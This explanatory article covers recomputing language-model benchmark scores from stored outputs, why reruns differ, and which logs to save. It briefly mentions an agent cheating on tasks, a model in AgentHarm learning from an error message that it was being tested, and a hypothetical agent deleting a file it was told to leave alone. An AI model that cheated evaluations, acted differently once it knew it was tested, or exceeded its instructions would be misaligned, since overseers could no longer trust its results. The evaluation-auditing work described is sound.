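# Recomputing language-model evaluations from stored outputs, and what it costs to run them

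## What does it mean to recompute a benchmark result without running the model?

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items. Software known as a harness sends the items to the model, then records and grades its responses. The result is a score, usually the percentage of items the model got right. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and government institutes use them to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

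A benchmark run uses the model only to produce output, which may be text, a set of probabilities, or a series of actions. The rest is mostly ordinary data processing, which anyone with the stored output can repeat, check, and correct. Without the stored output, the only check is a new run, which costs money and may not give the same answers. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, every benchmark run already generates a record of each item and response, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the total score.

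### The five stages behind a score

Suppose the item is an invented arithmetic problem in which a school buys 6 boxes of pencils at $3 a box, and the model has to give the total cost. The reference answer, which the model does not see, is 18.

The harness first builds a prompt by wrapping the question in a template, adding instructions about the form of the answer, and perhaps putting a few solved examples in front. These choices can change a score substantially. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% on multiple-choice science questions in one common layout and 81.3% on the same questions in another.

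In the next step, generation, the model reads the prompt and writes its response one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Running a trained model this way is called inference. The harness usually sets a token budget, which is the most tokens the model may use in one attempt. For the pencil question, the model might write, "6 boxes at $3 each, so the school pays $18.00." Once this response is saved, it is called a stored output.

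A stored output can be numbers instead of text. For multiple-choice questions, some harnesses record the probability the model gives to each option instead of having it write an answer. *RAMP* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, saved the raw scores behind those probabilities. It later recomputed 16,140 decisions from the files, and every one matched.

The third stage is extraction, in which a rule finds the final answer in the text and tidies it, so that "$18.00" becomes 18. The fourth is grading, in which a grader turns the output into a score. The grader can be a matching rule, a set of software tests, a person, or another language model acting as an LLM judge. Here a matching rule compares 18 with 18 and awards a point. Simple errors can occur at both stages. UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its Inspect evaluation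 software, warns of scorers that treat "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. A harder problem, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem, is that one answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested.

The last step is aggregation, where the harness combines the item scores into a total, and there is more than one way to do it. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects of unequal size, and Biderman and colleagues note that the result changes by several percentage points depending on whether it is averaged over all questions or over the 57 subject averages. When the model makes several independent attempts at each item, called trials, someone also has to decide what counts as success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives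 the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Given three trials, it passes all of them about 42% of the time and at least one about 98% of the time.

Of the five stages, only generation has to call the model under test. In Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, a user can run an evaluation with scoring switched off, keep the evaluation log (the full record of prompts, outputs, settings and errors), and score it later with a separate command.

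### Recalculation, re-scoring and re-running

Somebody who doubts a published score can go back to different points in this chain. How far back depends on what the evaluator kept.

| Operation | What it does | What it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Computes totals and error bars again from the item scores | Item-level data: a separate result for every item | Slips in arithmetic, missing items, odd weighting, weak spots behind a good average |
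| Re-scoring | Grades the stored outputs again, with the same grader or a different one | Stored outputs, the items with any reference answers, an extractor and a grader | Faults in extraction and grading, and how much the score depends on the grader |
| Re-running | Has the model produce new outputs for the same items | Access to the model, the prompts and settings, and money for inference | Whether the result recurs, and what a different prompt or setting does to it |

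Recalculation is the shallowest of the three because it leaves every individual mark unchecked, but it costs almost nothing and can reveal problems that an overall score hides. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown of the same results showed that it was wrong on 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

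The choices made in computing a total score can matter as much as the marks on individual answers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they answered repeated prompts, but the full ranking did not hold up when the paper audited it. Four more of its results depended on undocumented analysis choices, such as which measurement took precedence when two campaigns had covered the same prompt.

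When re-scoring gives the same marks as before, it shows that the scoring is repeatable, not that it is correct. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, produced every figure in its results without re-running a model, and a second scoring pass over one full batch agreed with the first. Applying the same rules to the same text should give the same marks, so changing the rules is a more informative test.

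*CAE-Bench* (2026) is one example, and it shows that recalculation and re-scoring can be hard to tell apart. Its agents write programs that solve engineering simulations. The researchers saved each program's numerical errors, so they could compare four scoring rules of varying strictness without running the programs again. They could not have done this from the final marks alone. GPT-6.2 Astra came first under all four rules.

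Only re-running the model can fix a fault in the prompt or in the generation itself. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. It scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The stored outputs of the eight-token run are enough to diagnose the fault, because the responses visibly break off, but no extractor can recover an answer that the model never reached.

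These operations correspond roughly to a distinction that scientists in other fields have debated for decades. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability as getting consistent results from studies that each collect their own data. Recalculation and re-scoring with the original grader are both reproduction. Re-scoring with a different grader keeps the data but changes the method, so it is more of a robustness check. Re-running the model collects new data, so it counts as replication, but a narrow kind because the questions stay the same. A model that memorised those questions during training could repeat its inflated score every time.

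The National Academies committee found that different fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses, so the words alone are a poor guide. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, used "replicability" for work that reuses an author's own materials. The ACM definitions quoted in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) use "reproducibility" for the same work. That study tried to repeat software-engineering experiments that had used commercial models, and it concluded that neither term fitted its work well, partly because the models may have changed in the meantime.

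### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a harness asks a model 200 questions, stores the 200 responses and marks 128 of them correct, for a score of 64.0%. A reader who has the item scores can recalculate the result by adding them up, which gives 128 out of 200 and confirms the arithmetic.

Then she opens some of the 72 responses that the harness marked wrong. One ends "so the total is 1,242", and the reference answer is 1242. The extractor had stopped at the comma and passed only the 1 to the grader. She changes the rule to accept commas and reruns it on the stored text. This finds 9 more correct answers, raising the score by 4.5 points to 137 out of 200, or 68.5%, with no new inference.

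She has to apply the repaired rule to all 200 responses, because a more permissive extractor may pick up a number from the middle of the working and mark a right answer wrong. In this example, that happens to none of the original 128. If the benchmark compares several models, she has to re-score the others too, or only one model will benefit from the repair.

Because the text stayed fixed, the 4.5-point change came entirely from repairing the extractor. If she had also rerun the model, she might have got 66% or 71%, and she couldn't have worked out from the two totals alone how much of the change came from the repair and how much from the model answering differently. She still doesn't know whether the model is responsible for all 63 remaining failures. Some of the questions may have wrong reference answers, and no change to the extractor would reveal that.

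A shift of 4.5 points is small compared with those in one real case. Verma scored a fixed set of Qwen3-8B's responses to the same 1,319 mathematics problems with three plausible extractors. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.59%, in part because it repeatedly extracted intermediate arithmetic. The experiment doesn't establish which figure is closest to the truth; that would require labeling a sample of the answers by hand.

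### When the item is a task for an agent

An agent is a model that works through a task in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and using what they return to decide its next step. The prompts, tools and loop around the model are its scaffold. Each trial produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of steps, instead of a single response. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written partly by staff of the British and American government AI institutes, lists what a log of such a run can contain: messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results, file operations, network requests, timestamps and error codes.

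Even a complete trajectory may not be enough to grade the attempt. In Anthropic's example, an agent that books flights may write at the end that it has made the booking, but the attempt succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. The output is therefore the trajectory plus the state that the agent left behind. If the evaluator deletes the database after the run, a later grader may have little more than the agent's claim. Coding tasks are similar. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, grades an agent's repair by running the project's tests. To re-score such an attempt, an auditor needs the changed code and a working copy of the test environment. Re-scoring takes computing time, but the agent's model does not have to run.

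Generation is also harder to separate from its environment in an agent benchmark. In a question-and-answer benchmark the harness supplies the prompt once, but an agent receives new input at every step, so a tool that fails at step five affects everything the agent does from step six onwards. The log will show the failure, but nobody can correct for it afterwards, because no one knows what the agent would have done with a working tool.

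Re-scoring with an LLM judge does need inference, though not by the model under test. According to Anthropic, such graders cost more than code and may not return the same verdict twice. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect leaves an item unscored if the judge's reply contains no readable verdict. Stored outputs also make it easy to test the judge. An example in UK AISI's documentation passes one log to four grader models from four companies, so any difference in the totals comes from the grading.

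A judge's replies are also model output and are worth keeping for the same reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, tells evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to keep the judge's logs along with those of the model under test. With both sets of logs, a reader can see why an item failed, or extract the verdicts again if the harness misread them, without running any model.

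### Where the practice came from

The idea is older than language models. In the early 1990s, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose field relied on heavy computer processing of seismic recordings, proposed that researchers routinely share data and code so that others could reproduce their results.

The early landmark for language models is HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford University. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task and published every raw prompt and completion (the text the model returned). The project took 4,939 runs and more than 17 million queries, and the commercial models alone cost $38,001 in fees. Publishing the results gave outsiders evidence that few of them could have paid to produce.

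In April 2023, Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* that this should become normal. They cited an earlier analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results, and warned that as benchmarks grew, readers would increasingly have to accept scores without checking them or pay to recreate them. One of their four guidelines asks researchers to release all recorded results for each system on each item, including full or partial traces where they exist. They allowed for exceptions such as privacy, and cited HELM as evidence that such releases were feasible. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has since incorporated HELM's records and holds more than 10.7 million responses to about 160,000 items.

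## Why does running the model again not give the same result?

A new run can differ from an old one because the software picks words at random, computers round numbers, a different program or company is serving the model, or the questions have changed. Evaluators can control much of this when they run a model on their own machines, but far less when they use a hosted model, which they may not be able to run again once the provider retires it.

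### Random sampling and temperature

At each step a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software running the model converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature T, a token with logit z_i has the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

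where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with logits of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the software picks the first one 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software treats it as an instruction to take the highest logit every time. This is called greedy decoding.

Two runs at temperature 1 will usually produce different text. Greedy decoding also often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw and many evaluators have assumed that its output is repeatable.

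### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common for running language models. Just above 1, the next number that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Anything in between has to go up or down:

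- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1

In the second line, each small number is added to the 1 separately and is too small to change it. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

A model performs a vast number of such sums for every token. The graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. The fastest way to split a sum depends on how much work arrives at once, and providers usually process many customers' requests together in a batch. The order in which the GPU adds the numbers for one customer's request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

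Results vary because the size of the batch changes with the load on the server. Horace He and colleagues gave this explanation in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Many people had blamed parallel processing itself, since a GPU's threads can finish in any order. But according to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, a typical pass through a model usually contains no additions that this would affect.

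The rounding usually makes no difference, because one token is clearly more probable than the rest. It can change the output when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, which then influenced the rest of the answer.

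Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that the server would batch them. The two responses to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and a few pairs matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no matching stretch.

### How far scores move at temperature zero

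Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across the twelve, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Some of that difference comes from the size of the test, since one changed answer moves an AIME score by 3.3 points. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME, probably because shorter answers contain fewer near-ties.

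Agents' scores also vary between runs, including on a much larger test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs of each combination at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 trajectories in all. The same agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small differences grew into different strategies. The tools an agent uses can also add variation, for example through timing.

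DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer of the tasks at temperature zero: 20.4%, compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature in the same scaffold. An evaluator who chooses zero to make results repeatable may gain little repeatability and understate what the model can do.

More runs are a better remedy, but an expensive one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an improvement half as large costs four times as much.

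A model's answer can change in wording without changing in score. Verma tested prefix caching, in which the server reuses its earlier work when several prompts begin the same way. Turning it on changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers to school mathematics problems, depending on the model, but average accuracy moved by less than a percentage point. Between 1% and 2% of the answers went from right to wrong, and about as many or slightly more went from wrong to right.

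That result may not carry over to other tasks. *Attention to Detail* (2026) tested five models and found that caching and the choice of attention backend (the routine for one of the model's main calculations) could change accuracy by as much as switching to a model of a different size. When Verma also switched the attention backend, 39% to 55% of answers changed, compared with under 1% when rerunning the same one. Instability can be hard to reproduce. In one of Verma's experiments, placing a prompt in a batch of eight changed the answer from token 58 onwards, but five repeats on the same model gave identical text throughout.

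### Different engines and different hosts

An inference engine is the program that loads and runs a model. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with a reference implementation, using the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the same prompts and the same type of GPU. They used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% on school mathematics problems in the reference implementation and 61.87% in Ollama, which is popular for running models locally.

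Two of Ollama's defaults contributed more to this 16.6-point gap than rounding did. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to each prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. It also penalized repeated words, which hampers a model working through a calculation, and switching that off raised the score by 11.67 points. The researchers tested the two changes separately, so the gains don't simply add up. Evaluators can correct such defaults once they know about them. The remaining numerical differences are harder to remove, and some moved scores by about 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, or seven of its 198 science questions.

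A researcher who used only one of these engines would not have found the problem by repeating the run. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration with twelve random seeds, and both the 78.47% and the 61.87% had a standard deviation of zero across those seeds.

The choice of engine can affect safety results too. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards, varied by 8.9 points between engines. Yet researchers often don't report which engine they used. Pape and colleagues found that only 36% of 2,257 conference papers with locally run language models and no released code named the engine.

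With a hosted model, the customer usually can't see the engine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, tested several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) through different hosting companies. Every model's score on GPQA Diamond differed between hosts. Many of the causes were mundane, such as rate limits, empty replies and token limits lower than advertised. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached Amazon Bedrock correctly, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch AI counted persistent errors as wrong answers, which it does not normally do, so a careful evaluator would probably see smaller gaps. It also found that hosts served newer models noticeably worse, and those are the models people most want to evaluate.

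Chance is unlikely to explain all of these differences. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis averaged 32 runs of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition for each host, and surprising differences between hosts remained (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

A routing service adds to the problem because it may send successive queries to different hosts. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used a routing service to classify sentences from British party manifestos. They concluded that the usual advice to social scientists, to choose an open-weight model and set the temperature to zero, is not enough when queries go through such a service. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a hosted model is best understood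 as one provider's service, which changes over time, and that the model's name alone does not identify that service.

### A re-run of HELM, item by item

As part of *Every Eval Ever*, a project to put evaluation results into a common format, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-ran three open-weight models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the new scores with HELM's published records.

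They compared scores item by item instead of comparing totals. They matched items using a fingerprint computed from the full prompt and the first correct answer, then counted how often the old and new scores were identical. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the overall agreement as good, but there were exceptions.

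All three failures came from Entity-Matching, a test built from pairs of product listings. The old and new runs each had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but the items themselves were all different. HELM's code builds a table of candidate pairs and draws a sample from it using a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. The researchers confirmed this by running the code with the old software, which reproduced the official items, and with the new software, which reproduced their own. Matching items by identification number would therefore have compared answers to different questions.

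The largest disagreement among the matched items was for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of logical reasoning. The official completions were all empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and earned low but non-zero scores. Under HELM's settings, the software stopped at the first line break. Each completion in the official run began with a line break, so the software discarded everything after it. That run apparently used a hosting company, Together.ai, whereas the new one used Hugging Face's transformers library on a local machine. The official score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well Pythia reasons. The researchers could discover this only because HELM had also kept lower-level records of what the host returned.

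On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed on about 92% of pairs for all three models. This benchmark uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is expected. If a run has probability p of scoring a point on an item, two independent runs agree when both succeed or both fail, which has the probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If the model had a 4% chance of getting each item right, the runs would agree 92.3% of the time, almost always because both had failed. So high agreement on a hard test is weak evidence that a model gets the same facts right each time. The WikiFact comparison was also slightly uneven, because the official files held one completion per item and the new ones held five.

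Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly in Pythia's answers. Batzner and colleagues suspected the serving software but could not separate its effect from those of numerical precision or the exact model version. They also had favourable conditions, with small open-weight models, short questions and unusually complete records. According to IBM Research, only 2% of the results in the project's database include the platform that served the model.

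### What deterministic inference achieves and costs

Batch-invariant inference addresses the batching problem by making the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines released code that did this for Qwen3-8B, and two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes based on the idea.

Deterministic output is slower because the GPU can no longer choose the fastest way to split each sum. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower method and the rate fell to 415.

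Their own system, LLM-42, avoids much of this slowdown. It generates text normally, then periodically recomputes the latest tokens in a fixed order and goes back if they don't match. More than half of the requests in their tests never had to go back. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to control their shape, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic method adds about 1.8% to response time. These two results can't be compared directly, because CoRun's baseline is the slow batch-invariant method and EigenAI's is ordinary inference.

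Deterministic modes don't always give identical results either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang, comparing logits bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the engine divided up the prompt, and the use of caching. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every category of test, and one vLLM configuration matched in none of the 90 cases where the prompt was divided differently. A mismatch in the logits may not change the text, but it removes the guarantee that the text will be the same. The researchers' own engine, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof and matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

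Yuan and colleagues suggest a simpler method, doing the arithmetic in FP32. On the three benchmarks in their main results, this cut the standard deviation of accuracy to 0.37 points or less, though it did not remove every difference. All of these methods require control over the machine that runs the model, so customers of a hosted model benefit only if the provider adopts them.

### When a model changes or is retired

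Providers can change a hosted model's software without telling anyone, so Pape and colleagues advise treating results from hosted models as valid for the date of the test. Eventually the provider withdraws the model. Anthropic's reason, quoted by Haggstrom in *On model weight preservation*, is that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models.

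A company may retire a model less than two years after releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives that date and lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring models.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly or uses heavily in-house for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this goes further than anything he has seen from other AI labs, but that practical access to old models remains unsolved.

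A company that has kept a model's weights can repeat an old evaluation, but it also needs the old inference engine and settings to be confident of matching the score. Outsiders also need the company's permission. Without it, stored outputs may be their only evidence of how the model behaved.

### Exact replay or statistical agreement?

Rerunning a model rarely produces the same text. Verma separates three standards for comparing runs: identical tokens, task results that stay within a set tolerance, and averages that agree within statistical error. Which standard a rerun should meet depends on the claim being checked.

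| Claim | What a re-run has to show |
|---|---|
| The model scores about 64% on this benchmark | An average within the statistical error |
| Model A beats model B by 2 points | A gap that persists over enough runs of both models |
| Changing the engine did no harm | Few changes from right to wrong on the same items |
| This software fault caused that strange answer | The same tokens, until someone removes the fault |
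| The agent took this action once | Nothing, if the stored trajectory is genuine |

Exact replay is most useful for finding faults. If the model produces identical text every time, an engineer who changes one thing and sees a different answer knows that the change caused it. Gond and colleagues also mention audits and software testing. Exact replay could also help expose a falsified log.

Exact replay is a poor goal when estimating how good a model is, because it repeats just one of the many results the model could have produced. In one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time. Replaying a single run exactly would not show that spread. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars if the budget allows,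 and a single greedy run in FP32 if it doesn't.

Statistical agreement is also a fairer test of someone else's result. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 times the square root of 2). A re-run that lands 2 points below the published figure therefore doesn't suggest that the original was wrong. Matching averages don't prove that a re-run was faithful either, because two runs could reach the same average by answering different questions correctly, as might have happened with Entity-Matching.

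Rare behaviour may not recur when the model is run again. If an agent has a 5% chance of deleting a file it was told to leave alone, it will get through ten independent trials without deleting it about 60% of the time. Ten re-runs without a deletion would therefore do little to discredit a log that records one.

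## What has to be saved so that a score can be recomputed?

Since a new run may not reproduce an old one, an evaluator has to decide before the run what to save. For any benchmark, the record should include the items and their reference answers, the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and the version of the harness. What else it should include depends on how the grader works.

### The minimum record for each kind of task

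| Kind of task | What to save | What becomes impossible if a part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice scored by probabilities | The log-probability of every option, preferably token by token, and each option's length | Without the lengths, correcting for long options. Without the losing options, trying another scoring rule |
| Free text | The whole output before any trimming, and the reason it ended | Without the full text, repairing the extractor. Without the reason, telling a cut-off answer from a wrong one |
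| Code | The program, the tests and an image of the environment | Without the program or tests, grading it again. Without the image, ruling out a changed library as the cause of a failure |
| Judged answers | The output, plus the judge's exact model, prompt, rubric and full reply | Without the model, prompt and rubric, repeating the grading. Without the reply, checking whether the harness misread the verdict |
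| Agent tasks | Every message, tool call and tool result, the final state, and everything the grader received | Without the steps, finding out how the agent got there. Without the final state, checking that it did the work. Without the grader's input, separating the agent's mistakes from the grader's |

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. It is zero for a certainty and negative otherwise. For an answer of several tokens, the harness adds up the tokens' log-probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower. Some harnesses compensate by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. Suppose a one-token option has a log-probability of −2 and a four-token option has a total of −4. The short option wins on the total, but the long one wins on the average per token, −1 against −2. A reader can compute both results from the totals and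 token counts, but not from the name of the winning option alone.

With free text, the evaluator should save the output before the harness trims it, or the record may end up like Pythia's empty completions in HELM. The evaluator should also save the reason the output ended, because an extractor may find no answer whether the model rambled or ran out of tokens. OpenAI's *output items* reference page for stored evaluation results lists fields for this reason and for the maximum number of tokens.

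If the model answers an item several times, every answer is worth keeping. HELM's published WikiFact file holds one completion per item instead of five. Batzner and colleagues found that, for every item, the file's score for matching the answer within five attempts is identical to its score for a single attempt. Nobody can recompute the real five-attempt score from that file.

To rescore code, an evaluator has to save an environment image, a snapshot of the operating system, libraries and files, because a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the program. The Entity-Matching mismatch, for example, was caused by an updated library. A list of package versions takes much less space than an image, but it only helps while those versions are still available.

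In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct exactly because the agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. The outputs should include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because graders cause some of the variation in scores.

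How much of the log an auditor needs depends on her question. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the steps alone may be enough to see whether an agent did anything impressive, but deciding whether it cheated also requires the full instructions and constraints. An auditor may also need the tool results. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, in which error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed that it was being tested, and researchers noticed only later. A log of only the agent's messages would not have shown the cause.

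### One loss, two perplexities

Sometimes a single missing number makes a score impossible to interpret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. The harness adds up the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens to get a total loss L, divides by a count N, and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(L / N)

N can be the number of tokens, words or bytes. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, even though the total loss is the same. Researchers often use this test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Some compression projects include scripts that report perplexity per token, while the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program from the research lab EleutherAI, reports it per word and per byte. Someone who compared 5.47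 from one of those scripts with 8.79 from the harness might conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, when both figures describe the same unchanged model.

Converting between per-token and per-word perplexity requires the average number of tokens per word. The natural logarithm of 5.47 is 1.70, which is the loss per token, and the logarithm of 8.79 is 2.17, the loss per word. Dividing 2.17 by 1.70 gives about 1.28 tokens per word, and raising 5.47 to the power of 1.28 gives 8.79, apart from rounding.

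The ratio differs between models because they split text into tokens differently. OPT-6.7B, an older model, has a perplexity of 10.86 when counted by token and 12.29 when counted by word, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word. The choice of N also affects comparisons between models. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is 50% of OPT's when counted by token and 72% when counted by word. If an evaluator saves the total loss and the token, word and byte counts, readers can compute whichever version they need.

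### How LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that it gave Meta's LLaMA 65B a much lower MMLU score than Meta's own paper did. Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, tested several models with three programs that all claimed to run MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports these scores, among others:

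| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored 6.6 points higher than Falcon-40B in HELM but 3.9 points lower in the LM Evaluation Harness. Stricter scoring in the harness doesn't by itself explain the difference, because GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher there than in HELM.

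The prompts differed slightly. The LM Evaluation Harness left out a line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" above the options. The programs also scored the answers in different ways:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and ignored everything else the model might have written.
- HELM had the model write its answer and checked for the right letter.
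- The LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of four complete answers, each made up of a letter and the text of the option.

Hugging Face illustrates the difference with a model whose most likely next token is "Zygote". The original code still awards a point if the right letter is more probable than the other three letters, whereas HELM marks the answer wrong. The original code needs only the probabilities of the four letters and HELM needs only the token the model would write, so the minimum record for one score isn't enough to recompute the other.

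A fuller record from the LM Evaluation Harness could have narrowed the gap without a new run. Each complete answer began with its letter, so a token-by-token record would have included the letter's log-probability, and a reader could have applied the original rule to it. That number can't be recovered from a single total for each answer. The prompts would still have differed slightly, and only a new run could correct for that. EleutherAI's contributors eventually changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

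HELM has scored only the answers that models write, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). This approach suits hosted models because their providers don't always reveal probabilities.

### Inside an Inspect log

Inspect writes one log for each task it runs. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes the contents, which include:

- `status`: whether the run succeeded, failed or is still going
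- `eval`: the task, dataset, model, software versions and settings
- `plan`: the steps that the harness took with each item
- `samples`: every item with its input, output, reference answer and score
- `reductions`: the combined score for each item when there were several trials
- `results` and `stats`: the totals and the number of tokens used

The log's status is worth checking first, because Inspect also writes a log when a run stops early. A partial log may not be a fair sample of the benchmark if the short items finished first. A program can read the totals from the log's header without loading the samples, which helps when the log is large, but it can't recompute a score from the header alone.

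If someone changes an item's score, Inspect's log keeps the old value alongside the new one and records who made the change and why. Inspect then recalculates the totals. A separate command can turn the log into a configuration file for a new run.

By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail. UK AISI explains that this is enough to check that the right data is being sent and received, without the overhead of storing everything. It may not be enough to explain a problem like Pythia's empty completions, so an evaluator who expects one can switch on full logging.

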